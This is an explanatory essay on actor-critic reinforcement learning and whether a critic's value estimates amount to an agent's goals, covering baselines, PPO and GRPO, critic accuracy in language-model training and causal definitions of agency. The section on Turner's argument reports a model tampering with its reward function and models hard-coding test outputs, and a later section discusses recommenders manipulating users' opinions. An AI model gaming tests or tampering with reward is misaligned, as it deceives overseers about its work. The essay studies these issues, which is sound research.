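Training should move the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. The derivative of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p$ equals $p\,\nabla \log p$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average, which an agent can estimate by acting and seeing what happens:

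$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

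The agent therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works. It acts, adds up the reward, and makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the total. This algorithm is called REINFORCE. One refinement replaces $R(\tau)$ with $G_t$, the return from time $t$ on, because an action can't affect rewards already earned.

### Subtracting a baseline

Now subtract some function of the state, $b(s_t)$, from each return. This changes the gradient by the average of $b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ over the actions that the policy might take in $s$. That average is

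$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the contributions of the baseline $b$ to the expected gradient cancel across actions. The proof works for any $b$ that doesn't depend on the action, even an inaccurate one.

A pair of levers makes this concrete. The left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. The policy network outputs a number for each lever, called a logit, and turns the two logits into probabilities:

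$$\pi_{\text{left}} = \frac{e^{x_{\text{left}}}}{e^{x_{\text{left}}} + e^{x_{\text{right}}}}$$

If the levers are equally likely, the derivative of $\log \pi_{\text{left}}$ with respect to the left logit is 0.5, and the derivative of $\log \pi_{\text{right}}$ is −0.5. Each pull then contributes the following to the gradient on the left logit:

| Baseline | After pulling left | After pulling right | Average | Variance |
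|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 | −0.5 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | −0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 × (1 − 100) = −49.5 | −0.5 × (0 − 100) = 50 | 0.25 | about 2,475 |

The true value of the situation is 0.5, and with that as the baseline, a single pull gives the exact gradient. With a value estimate of 100 as the baseline, the agent would need about 40,000 pulls to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. But the gradient estimates still average 0.25, so the policy still learns to prefer the left lever. An estimate of −100 wouldn't change that preference either.

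The baseline can even come from a critic that has information the agent lacks. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to solve maths problems and gave the critic, but not the model, the reference answer and a solution. This causes no bias as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the action the policy is about to take. But the extra information makes it hard to treat the critic's forecasts as the agent's own desirabilities in Jeffrey's sense, since those have to be based on the agent's beliefs.

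A baseline still affects how fast and how reliably a policy learns, and when samples are limited, it can determine whether the policy learns at all. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) found that agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

### Bootstrapping

The proof covers estimates that the algorithm subtracts from the real return, but not bootstrapping, where an estimate replaces part of that return. The one-step error that trained the actor on the grid, $\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$, contains two estimates. Mistakes in $\hat{V}(s_t)$ still average out because that term is a baseline, but mistakes in $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ don't, because the next state depends on the action.

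Suppose the left lever now opens a room where the agent will collect 1 point, and the right lever opens an empty room. The critic wrongly values the first room at 0.2 and the empty one at 0.6. When both actions are equally likely, the expected gradient on the left logit is a quarter of the difference between their scores (left minus right). Scoring the actions by their real returns gives 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25, which favors the left lever. Scoring them by one-step errors gives 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.1, so the policy learns to pull the right lever, which leads to the room the critic values more but earns no reward.

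A critic that keeps learning will lower its estimate for the empty room as the agent keeps finding nothing there. The estimate for the other room is harder to fix, because by the time the critic has made that correction, the policy may have almost stopped pulling the left lever, so the agent produces little data about the other room.

PPO usually computes its advantages by a method called generalised advantage estimation, which has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much it bootstraps:

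$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, only the one-step error counts. If $\lambda$ is 1, the critic's estimates for later states cancel in pairs and leave the real return minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$, so the baseline proof applies again. Values in between mix the two. For the two rooms, without discounting, the score for the left lever exceeds the score for the right lever by

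$$\lambda \times 1 + (1-\lambda)(0.2 - 0.6) = 1.4\lambda - 0.4$$

The policy learns to pull the left lever if $\lambda$ is above about 0.29. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice, the gradient is 0.23, close to the correct 0.25.

That reassurance holds only for short episodes. The real outcome's weight is multiplied by $\lambda$ with every further step, and each token of a language model's answer is a step. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the real outcome has a weight of less than $10^{-22}$ in the first token's advantage, and critic estimates make up the rest. Wei and colleagues avoid this by raising $\lambda$ for longer answers. The outcome's weight at the first token of a long answer is about 0.000045 in their most heavily bootstrapped runs and about 0.51 in their most lightly bootstrapped runs.

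Developers who train language models on problems with checkable answers often set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The advantage is then the final score minus the critic's estimate, as *EVPO* (2026) notes. A bad baseline can still change what the policy learns under PPO if it flips the sign of many advantages, because PPO limits how far a batch of data can move the policy, and the limit works differently for positive and negative advantages.

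### From REINFORCE to DQN

Other algorithms tie the policy more closely to the critic. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Its critic estimates $Q$, and its actor $\mu_\theta$ outputs a single action for each state. To improve the actor, DDPG calculates how $\hat{Q}$ would change if the torque were slightly higher or lower, then adjusts the actor's weights to move the torque uphill:

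$$\nabla J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

No reward appears in this formula. Rewards train the critic, and the actor learns about them only through $\hat{Q}$.

SAC works similarly but keeps some randomness in the policy. Its actor learns to match

$$\pi(a|s) \propto e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ controls the amount of randomness. If the critic mistakenly gives the levers $Q$-values of 0.2 and 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the actor learns to pull the worse lever 98% of the time.

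DQN, which DeepMind developed to play Atari games, has no actor. The agent computes $\hat{Q}$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves to explore. Changing the estimates therefore changes the agent's behaviour without further training.

| Algorithm | What the policy learns from | Result of an error in the critic | Does the agent need the critic to act? |
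|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Real returns, minus $\hat{V}$ for the current state | More noise, but the same gradient on average | No |
| PPO | A mixture of real rewards and $\hat{V}$ for later states | A bias, which is usually larger when $\lambda$ is lower | No |
| DDPG and SAC | $\hat{Q}$ only | The actor learns the error | No |
| DQN | There is no separate policy | The agent acts on the error at once | Yes |

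DQN's $\hat{Q}$ thus meets two of the four conditions for a utility: it helps choose actions, and it is present in the deployed system. (Tree search, as in AlphaZero, also uses a value estimate to choose actions.) In DDPG and SAC, "the policy pursues what the critic values" is a fair description of training, but the finished actor can run without the critic, and it will have copied the critic's preferences only in the kinds of state it trained on. In REINFORCE, and in PPO with $\lambda$ at 1, the policy and the critic are closer to separate learners trained on the same rewards. If they agree, it's because both have learned something about the reward.

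### How accurate are critics?

These differences would matter less if the critic were very accurate, because a policy that pursued real returns would then also pursue the critic's estimates. But the evidence suggests that critics are often quite inaccurate, even when their policies perform well.

Ilyas and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. For a two-legged walker, the value network predicted its training targets well, even in states it had not seen, but those targets partly consisted of the network's own earlier estimates. Its predictions of the returns the agent actually earned were off by about 50%. The agents kept improving anyway. The value network did reduce the noise in the gradient, but much less than a value function fitted to five million samples from the current policy.

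Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, found that value networks get stuck in poor solutions. They repeatedly searched slightly altered copies of the network for a better one, and the resulting policies earned higher returns on standard robot-control tasks. The improvement fits either role for the critic, since better estimates reduce both noise and bias.

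In language models, researchers can measure a critic's errors more directly. They can stop an answer partway, have the model finish it many times, and compare the critic's estimate with the fraction of completions that get the problem right. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used 256 completions at each reasoning step for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured success rate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training.

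They also tested whether the critic could recognise a good move. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the step with the highest success rate. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. Yet the same critics explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates a well-trained critic.

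Both results can be true because most of the variation may lie between problems. For example, a model might solve half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 at every step for the first half and 0.05 at every step for the second has an explained variance of 0.81, but it can't help choose between two ways to continue an answer because it gives both the same value.

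Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this pattern inside individual answers and call it value flattening. The model's chance of success often jumped from one step to the next, for example after a key insight, while the critic's estimate barely changed or even moved the wrong way. They trace the problem partly to the critic's training target. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final result $R$. If $v_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average estimate over the $T$ tokens, the loss is

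$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's output within the answer. Suppose the true chance of success at four points in a correct answer is 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. A critic that outputs these values has a loss of 0.325, while one that outputs their mean, 0.55, at every point has a loss of 0.2025.

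This can't be the whole explanation, because over enough answers, some of which fail, the true values would still have the lowest average loss. But the model rarely visits the same half-finished answer twice, and neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates, so the critic gets little evidence about where the true values change. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three widely spaced tokens per answer, which cut its error by 11% to 36% at the points they measured and also improved the policy.

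The ordinary PPO run is more relevant to the question of utility than the fix is. The policy's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 43% to 70% even though the critic's estimates were flattened. The policy had learned much that no one could have inferred from those estimates about which steps lead to correct answers.

If a critic's explained variance is negative, subtracting its estimates makes the advantages noisier. *EVPO* found that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, addresses this problem by first training a critic and an actor together for one pass through a set of tasks, then keeping the critic and discarding the actor. The critic therefore began the main run with a different policy from the one whose returns it had learned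 to predict.

Many developers now do without one. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and explain the results with a simple formula. If $c$ measures how closely an algorithm's average gradient points in the true direction, and $\nu$ measures its noise, then a gradient from a batch of $B$ trajectories has an expected alignment with the true gradient of roughly

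$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Bootstrapping typically lowers both $c$ and $\nu$. As a hypothetical example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 trajectories per batch, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 trajectories, and GRPO's is higher beyond that, because a larger batch reduces noise but not bias.

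The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at batches of about 1,000 but only matched the others. In a simulated running task with 200 steps per episode, the two versions of PPO with less bootstrapping were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch, 65,536. So a critic can help. But a language model trained by GRPO can learn to solve the same problems about as well without one, which would be strange if a model's goals came from its critic.

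One way to make a critic's score the explicit target of policy-gradient training is to use it as the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and continued to train the policy with the critic's calibrated estimate as the only reward. The policy rose above the level that PPO reached with real answers to check against, then lost the gain. With the estimate rounded to pass or fail, the policy matched ordinary PPO. In this setup the critic is a reward model, so whether the policy wants a high score depends on whether policies come to want their reward.

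### Is reward what the agent wants?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that agents trained with policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO generally don't become reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. If Turner is right, an agent trained this way is even less likely to pursue what its critic values, because the critic only forecasts reward.

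Turner starts from the gradient formula. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the robot's weights, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent the button or predict when someone will press it. Mikulik had already pointed out that reward arrives only after the policy has acted. Turner makes the stronger claim that reward determines which of the agent's computations get stronger and doesn't express how good an outcome is at all.

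Training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If the robot recognised a can and steered towards the bin, it gets better at recognising cans and steering towards the bin. A desire for reward can grow this way only if the robot already acts partly because it expects reward. Turner thought this unlikely early in training, when an agent has no concept of reward.

That step fails for language models, which have read about reinforcement learning before their own training with it starts. Turner accepts this in a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce it. As part of his evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a language model to tamper with its reward function. The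 model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If reaching a goal always earns reward, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This argument doesn't show that wanting reward is unlikely. If an agent trains on mazes, sonnets and tax returns, reward may be the main thing those tasks have in common, and Turner acknowledges that broad training could favour reward-seeking for this reason.

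Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Such an agent would eventually travel to the other side of the world for cocaine if it were extremely rewarding, but a person can avoid addiction by never trying the drug. An agent that already cares about putting rubbish in bins also has a reason not to press the reward button, because doing so would train it to care about pressing the button.

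The claim about algorithms also doesn't settle what a trained network can do. A simple network trained with REINFORCE to choose between two levers will learn to pull whichever one gives reward. If the levers are swapped after training, it will keep pulling the old one. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn to adapt if it receives its recent rewards as an input and the levers are swapped often during training. Even with its weights frozen, it can then change levers after a few zero rewards. It tracks reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more, even though REINFORCE is the kind of algorithm Turner had in mind. This doesn't prove that the network wants reward for its own sake, because it may only be using the rewards as evidence of which lever is right.

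In practice, the disagreement is often about language models that cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the tests' expected outputs into their code. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model found an unintended way to complete the task, and distinguishes it from trying to increase the reward signal itself. A reader of the follow-up objected that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", and that what counts as the task for them is closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended. The two positions are compatible, but the reader's point matters more for predicting what such a model will do. If the model pursues whatever the tests check, its reward function helps predict its behaviour even if the model doesn't care about the reward signal.

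### When the critic helps to choose

Brains may be a case in which the critic does hold the preferences. De Font Reaulx's 2026 slides describe a tension in using reward to model natural agents. Reward is supposed to be both a learning signal simple enough for a brain to have innately and the thing an agent ultimately tries to achieve. But people seem to want things, such as freedom, that no innate signal could detect.

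Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, proposes in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that a learned critic fills this gap. When a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's dopamine neurons gradually come to respond to the light instead of the pellet. The error $\delta$ behaves the same way as a critic learns to predict reward. If food follows the light only half the time, the neurons respond to the light about half as strongly. Herd suggests that in humans the same system assigns values to abstract ideas, so valuing freedom means having a critic that responds strongly to one's concept of it.

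The crucial difference from PPO is that, according to Herd, a person's critic helps determine their choices as they think, as well as providing a training signal for later. When someone deciding whether to change jobs imagines the new job, the critic estimates how good it would be, and that estimate influences the decision. Herd considers this view consistent with the work of Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, whose model of the brain includes a "thought assessor" that does roughly what Herd's critic does. In both accounts the brain evaluates a thought before acting on it, which makes the critic more like DQN's $\hat{Q}$ than like a baseline.

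If a future AI worked this way, developers could influence its goals by prompting it to think about human flourishing and then strengthening the connections from whatever was active to the critic. Herd cautions that developers would still need to decide what to make the system value, and that its values might shift later.

The proposal extrapolates a long way, since most of the precise evidence comes from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead. Herd also reports that dopamine responses depend on past rewards, which complicates the search for a fixed utility scale in the brain. Four pellets produce a strong response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently had ten. Herd accepts that when people act out of habit, the critic may play no part until the action is over, if at all.

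A commenter on Herd's post raised a harder case. Heroin would be extremely rewarding to the commenter, but the commenter doesn't want it. On the commenter's account, the actor stores this refusal as a learned behaviour. The behaviour was shaped by everything the critic has responded to so far, and it happens to generalise in a way that conflicts with the value the critic would assign to heroin once the commenter had tried it. Someone who studied the commenter's reward circuitry in isolation would conclude that heroin was highly desirable and miss that the commenter avoids it.

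Herd replies that the critic is very much involved in the refusal to take heroin. A person who considers taking it also imagines addiction, theft and squalor, and the critic assigns these a strongly negative value. If these consequences don't come to mind, the person predicts only that heroin will feel wonderful, and may well take it. Herd concedes that the actor controls much of what people do, but says it acts as the critic has trained it to, apart from errors of generalisation.

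The commenter is pointing to those errors, so the concession is larger than it looks. Still, the example confuses the pleasure of the drug, which is a reward, with the critic's estimate, which is a forecast. In someone who has never tried heroin, the forecast is based on what they have seen and heard, so it can be low even if the reward would be high. Refusing heroin therefore doesn't show that a person's choices and critic disagree at the time of the refusal.

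The example does show that the critic's estimate depends on experience the person has chosen to avoid. A single dose might raise the estimate sharply, but it would be odd to conclude that the person had wanted the drug all along. To find out whether the refusal is stored in the actor or the critic, someone would have to change one without changing the other. This is easy with two neural networks, but nobody can do it to a person.

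## Whose utility do causal definitions of agency find in an actor-critic system?

A formal definition of agency also relies on changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

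This definition falls between the two views of utility. It requires the consequences of a choice to explain the choice, which a summary of past choices cannot establish. But researchers can test for this by experimenting on the system, without having to find a goal represented inside it.

### Which variables does a mouse care about?

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time.

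A causal graph of this situation has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. If $D$ is the mouse's decision, $X$ its position and $U$ whether it gets the cheese, the graph is

$$D \to X \to U$$

The graph doesn't show that the mouse goes right *because* the cheese is usually there. To show this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that determines it. The mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of $X$ is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of $U$ is where the cheese tends to be. If somebody starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse has time to learn this, its policy changes, so the graph gets an arrow from the mechanism of $U$ to the mechanism of $D$.

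The mouse can adapt to a change only if it has time to learn. It has that time when a mechanism changes, because the change applies to every episode. A change to an ordinary variable, such as someone picking up the mouse and moving it, happens in a single episode after the mouse has finished learning.

The mouse also adapts to the ice. If it ended up on the side it chose only 25% of the time, it would do better to choose left. A further experiment can show that its position matters to it only as a means to getting the cheese. If the mouse learns that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to adapt to the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is. The method therefore labels $U$ a utility.

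A similar experiment identifies decisions. If the mouse's choice has no effect on anything, the mouse should stop adapting it to the location of the cheese. A variable that still responds to the cheese's location must be changing for some reason other than its effects.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. These include that every agent chooses the best available policy and learns about every change to a mechanism, and that the experimenter can set the mechanisms freely.

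The labels still depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines how a thermometer works, and this determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness, and the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint instead.

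### Two agents in one training run

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to an actor and a critic in a task that lasts one step. The actor picks an action $A$, which leads to a state $S$, which determines a reward $R$. The critic provides $Q$, a list with one predicted reward for each available action. The model gives the two parts different utilities:

$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The actor's utility $Y$ is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility $W$ is highest when that prediction is accurate.

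Suppose two actions, 0 and 1, lead to a rewarded state with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7. The reward is 1 in that state and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts (0.2, 0.7), so the actor picks action 1.

To test whether the actor adapts to how its actions affect the state, an experimenter has to change those effects and hold everything else fixed, including the critic. If the experimenter swaps the two probabilities, the critic's list is still (0.2, 0.7), so the actor's best choice is still action 1. The method therefore draws no arrow from the mechanism of $S$ to the actor's policy.

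If the rule for $Y$ changes to $-Q(A)$, by contrast, the actor switches to action 0. It would do this even if $Y$ no longer affected the critic's score $W$, so $Y$ is the actor's utility.

The critic does adapt to the swap, because its old prediction for action 1 is now wrong. But tracking the reward and the probabilities helps the critic only by raising $W$, which is its utility. If $W$ stopped depending on the reward, tracking them would no longer help. The method therefore finds two agents, and the reward is not the utility of either.

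That conclusion depends on the type of actor. Kenton and colleagues' actor learns only from the critic, as in DDPG. REINFORCE uses the critic only as a baseline, so an actor trained by it would still learn to pick action 0 if the experimenter froze the critic and swapped the probabilities. Under the same tests, the reward would then count as the actor's utility. For PPO on longer tasks, the answer should depend on how much the algorithm bootstraps, as it did in the two-room example.

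### Christiano's puzzle

Researchers also use causal graphs to predict what a system has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they can also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want to know whether the algorithm has an incentive to manipulate those opinions.

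Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea with a thought experiment in which the agent can choose its decision's effect on the user's opinions separately from the decision's other effects. If that choice would affect the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to control the opinions. In a graph with a single agent, this incentive can exist only if the opinions lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility.

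In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a problem for this rule in private correspondence that Kenton and colleagues describe. Someone could reasonably draw an actor-critic system as a single agent, with the critic's predictions as its only decision and $W$ as its utility. The actor would then be part of the environment. The critic's predictions affect $W$ along the path

$$Q \to Y \to W$$

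The state and the reward affect $W$ along a different path, which starts from the action:

$$A \to S \to R \to W$$

Neither the state nor the reward is on the path from $Q$, so the rule implies that the system has no incentive to influence them. That is clearly wrong in any practical sense, because in the example with two actions, training produces a system that reaches the rewarded state 70% of the time when it could have reached it only 20% of the time.

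Kenton and colleagues reply that the graph is mistaken. Their method finds two agents, and the rule applies only to graphs with one. This avoids the false conclusion but doesn't explain what the system as a whole is trying to do. Looking at each agent separately doesn't help either, because the actor's path to its utility is $A \to Y$, which also doesn't pass through the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers need a new concept for the two agents' combined influence.

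They also offer a simpler graph, $A \to S \to R$, in which a single agent chooses the action and the reward is its utility. The state is now on the path from action to reward, so the rule gives the intuitive answer. But they call this graph accurate without showing why a modeller may delete the critic.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal to make recommendation algorithms safer. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. In their graph, the algorithm's effect on the user's opinions is not on the path to its utility, so the proposal looks safe. But if developers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and the algorithm adapts to it. In both cases, training a score on real outcomes creates a connection between the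 world and the policy that the ordinary graph leaves out. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the rule is reliable only if nothing in the graph influences any mechanism other than the agents' policies.

### When two agents count as one

People often talk about a country or a company as if it wanted something, and this can be useful even though its members want different things. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a single agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does, including after someone intervenes.

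To make this precise, they compare a detailed model with a coarse one. Each variable in the coarse model corresponds to one or more variables in the detailed model. A function $\tau$ translates detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and a function $\omega$ translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model is a valid *abstraction* if

$$P_y\big(\tau(V)\big) = P^*_{\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

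for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ can translate. The left side is what happens if someone intervenes in the detailed model and then simplifies the result. The right side is what happens if someone makes the corresponding intervention directly in the coarse model. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention in the coarse model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

For the actor and critic, let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. In the detailed model, the critic's predictions are the true averages:

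$$Q(0) = (1-s_0)\,r_0 + s_0\,r_1, \qquad Q(1) = (1-s_1)\,r_0 + s_1\,r_1$$

The actor picks action 1 if $Q(0) \le Q(1)$ and action 0 otherwise. The coarse model keeps the action, the state and the reward exactly as they were and drops $Q$, $Y$ and $W$. Its single agent picks action 1 if

$$(1-s_0)\,r_0 + s_0\,r_1 \;\le\; (1-s_1)\,r_0 + s_1\,r_1$$

and action 0 otherwise. This is the actor's rule with the critic's formulas written out. The two models therefore choose the same action for any values of $s_0$, $s_1$, $r_0$ and $r_1$, which makes the coarse model a strong abstraction. The two sides of the inequality are also the expected rewards of the two actions, so the agent in the coarse model always maximises expected reward. This is Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 17: an actor and a critic, neither of which has the reward as its utility, together form an agent that does.

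The proposition resolves Christiano's puzzle, because it justifies using the graph $A \to S \to R$, where the state is on the path to the agent's utility. It doesn't make the critic's score the utility of the pair. The pair's utility is the reward, which comes from outside both networks, and the critic's predictions do not appear in the coarse model at all. (The reward is also not the only utility that fits, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour.)

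A group needs more than a common goal to count as one agent in this sense. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that share a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so modelling the two as one agent gives a false prediction. The actor and critic avoid this problem because the accurate critic's predictions do not depend on what the actor is doing, and there is only one solution for each set of probabilities.

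### Freezing the critic

Proposition 17 covers interventions on the action, the state and the reward, but not on the critic. $\omega$ has no translation for a change to the critic, because the coarse model has no critic to change. In the example with two actions, this makes a large difference:

| Situation | Critic's predictions for actions 0 and 1 | Actor's choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
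| Original probabilities | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Probabilities swapped, critic relearns | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Probabilities swapped, critic frozen | 0.2 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the critic can relearn, the actor and critic together behave like an agent that pursues the reward. If the critic is frozen, the actor keeps maximising $Q(A)$ and loses most of the reward. The coarse model correctly predicts the choice in the first two rows, but it would wrongly predict action 0 for the last row.

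Even a critic that keeps learning may never correct its prediction for an action that the actor doesn't take. In the proof, both of the critic's predictions are accurate, but its utility $W$ penalises only errors about the action taken. Suppose actions 0 and 1 are rewarded with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, but the critic predicts 0.1 and 0.2. The actor picks action 1, for which the critic's prediction is correct. Neither can improve its own utility by changing alone, so the pair can remain stuck with an average reward of 0.2 when 0.7 is available. The critic would correct its mistake if the actor occasionally tried action 0. The proposition therefore relies on something like the assumption that the agent keeps trying every action, which Turner questions in convergence proofs.

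The task also has only one step. In a longer task, the critic's target depends on what the actor will do later, and the actor's best choice depends on the critic, so each has to adapt to the other. The formulas in the proof don't describe this. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models represent the end point of learning and are not suited to studying the learning process, in which agents that learn at the same time can cycle.

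Real actors and critics are also far from perfect. A policy that followed the rankings of the critics Kazemnejad and colleagues tested would not behave much like an agent pursuing the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could relax the best-response requirement and ask whether the group is approximately one agent.

They tried a version of this with five simulated countries, whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed how much individual citizens wanted to pollute, then tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the results. Compared with always predicting the original pollution levels, the model's error was 89% lower when each country followed its median voter, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. A similar experiment could measure how closely a real actor and critic resemble a single agent by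 changing the environment or the reward during training and comparing the policy's response with the best response.

### What happens after training?

Most developers stop updating a policy's weights before they deploy it. Kenton and colleagues compare such a policy to a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it at the wrong times. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with its design process* adapts and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

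Regrouping the frozen parts doesn't change this. Any variable counts as an agent if its supposed utility is constant, since every choice maximises a constant. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour responds to some change in the other mechanisms. Their Proposition 16 shows that if none of the parts that make up a decision in the coarse model responds to such changes, the decision can't belong to a non-trivial agent. (The proof assumes a strong abstraction that doesn't merge different inputs to the decision.)

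Neither paper works out what this means for a deployed system that was trained with a critic, but the consequences are fairly clear. Proposition 17 assigns the reward as a utility to the actor and critic while the critic is learning, but it gives no reason to think that the finished policy has that utility. If the policy came from DDPG and its weights are fixed, deleting the critic or rewriting its predictions doesn't change what the policy does, so the policy can't be adapting to the critic's score.

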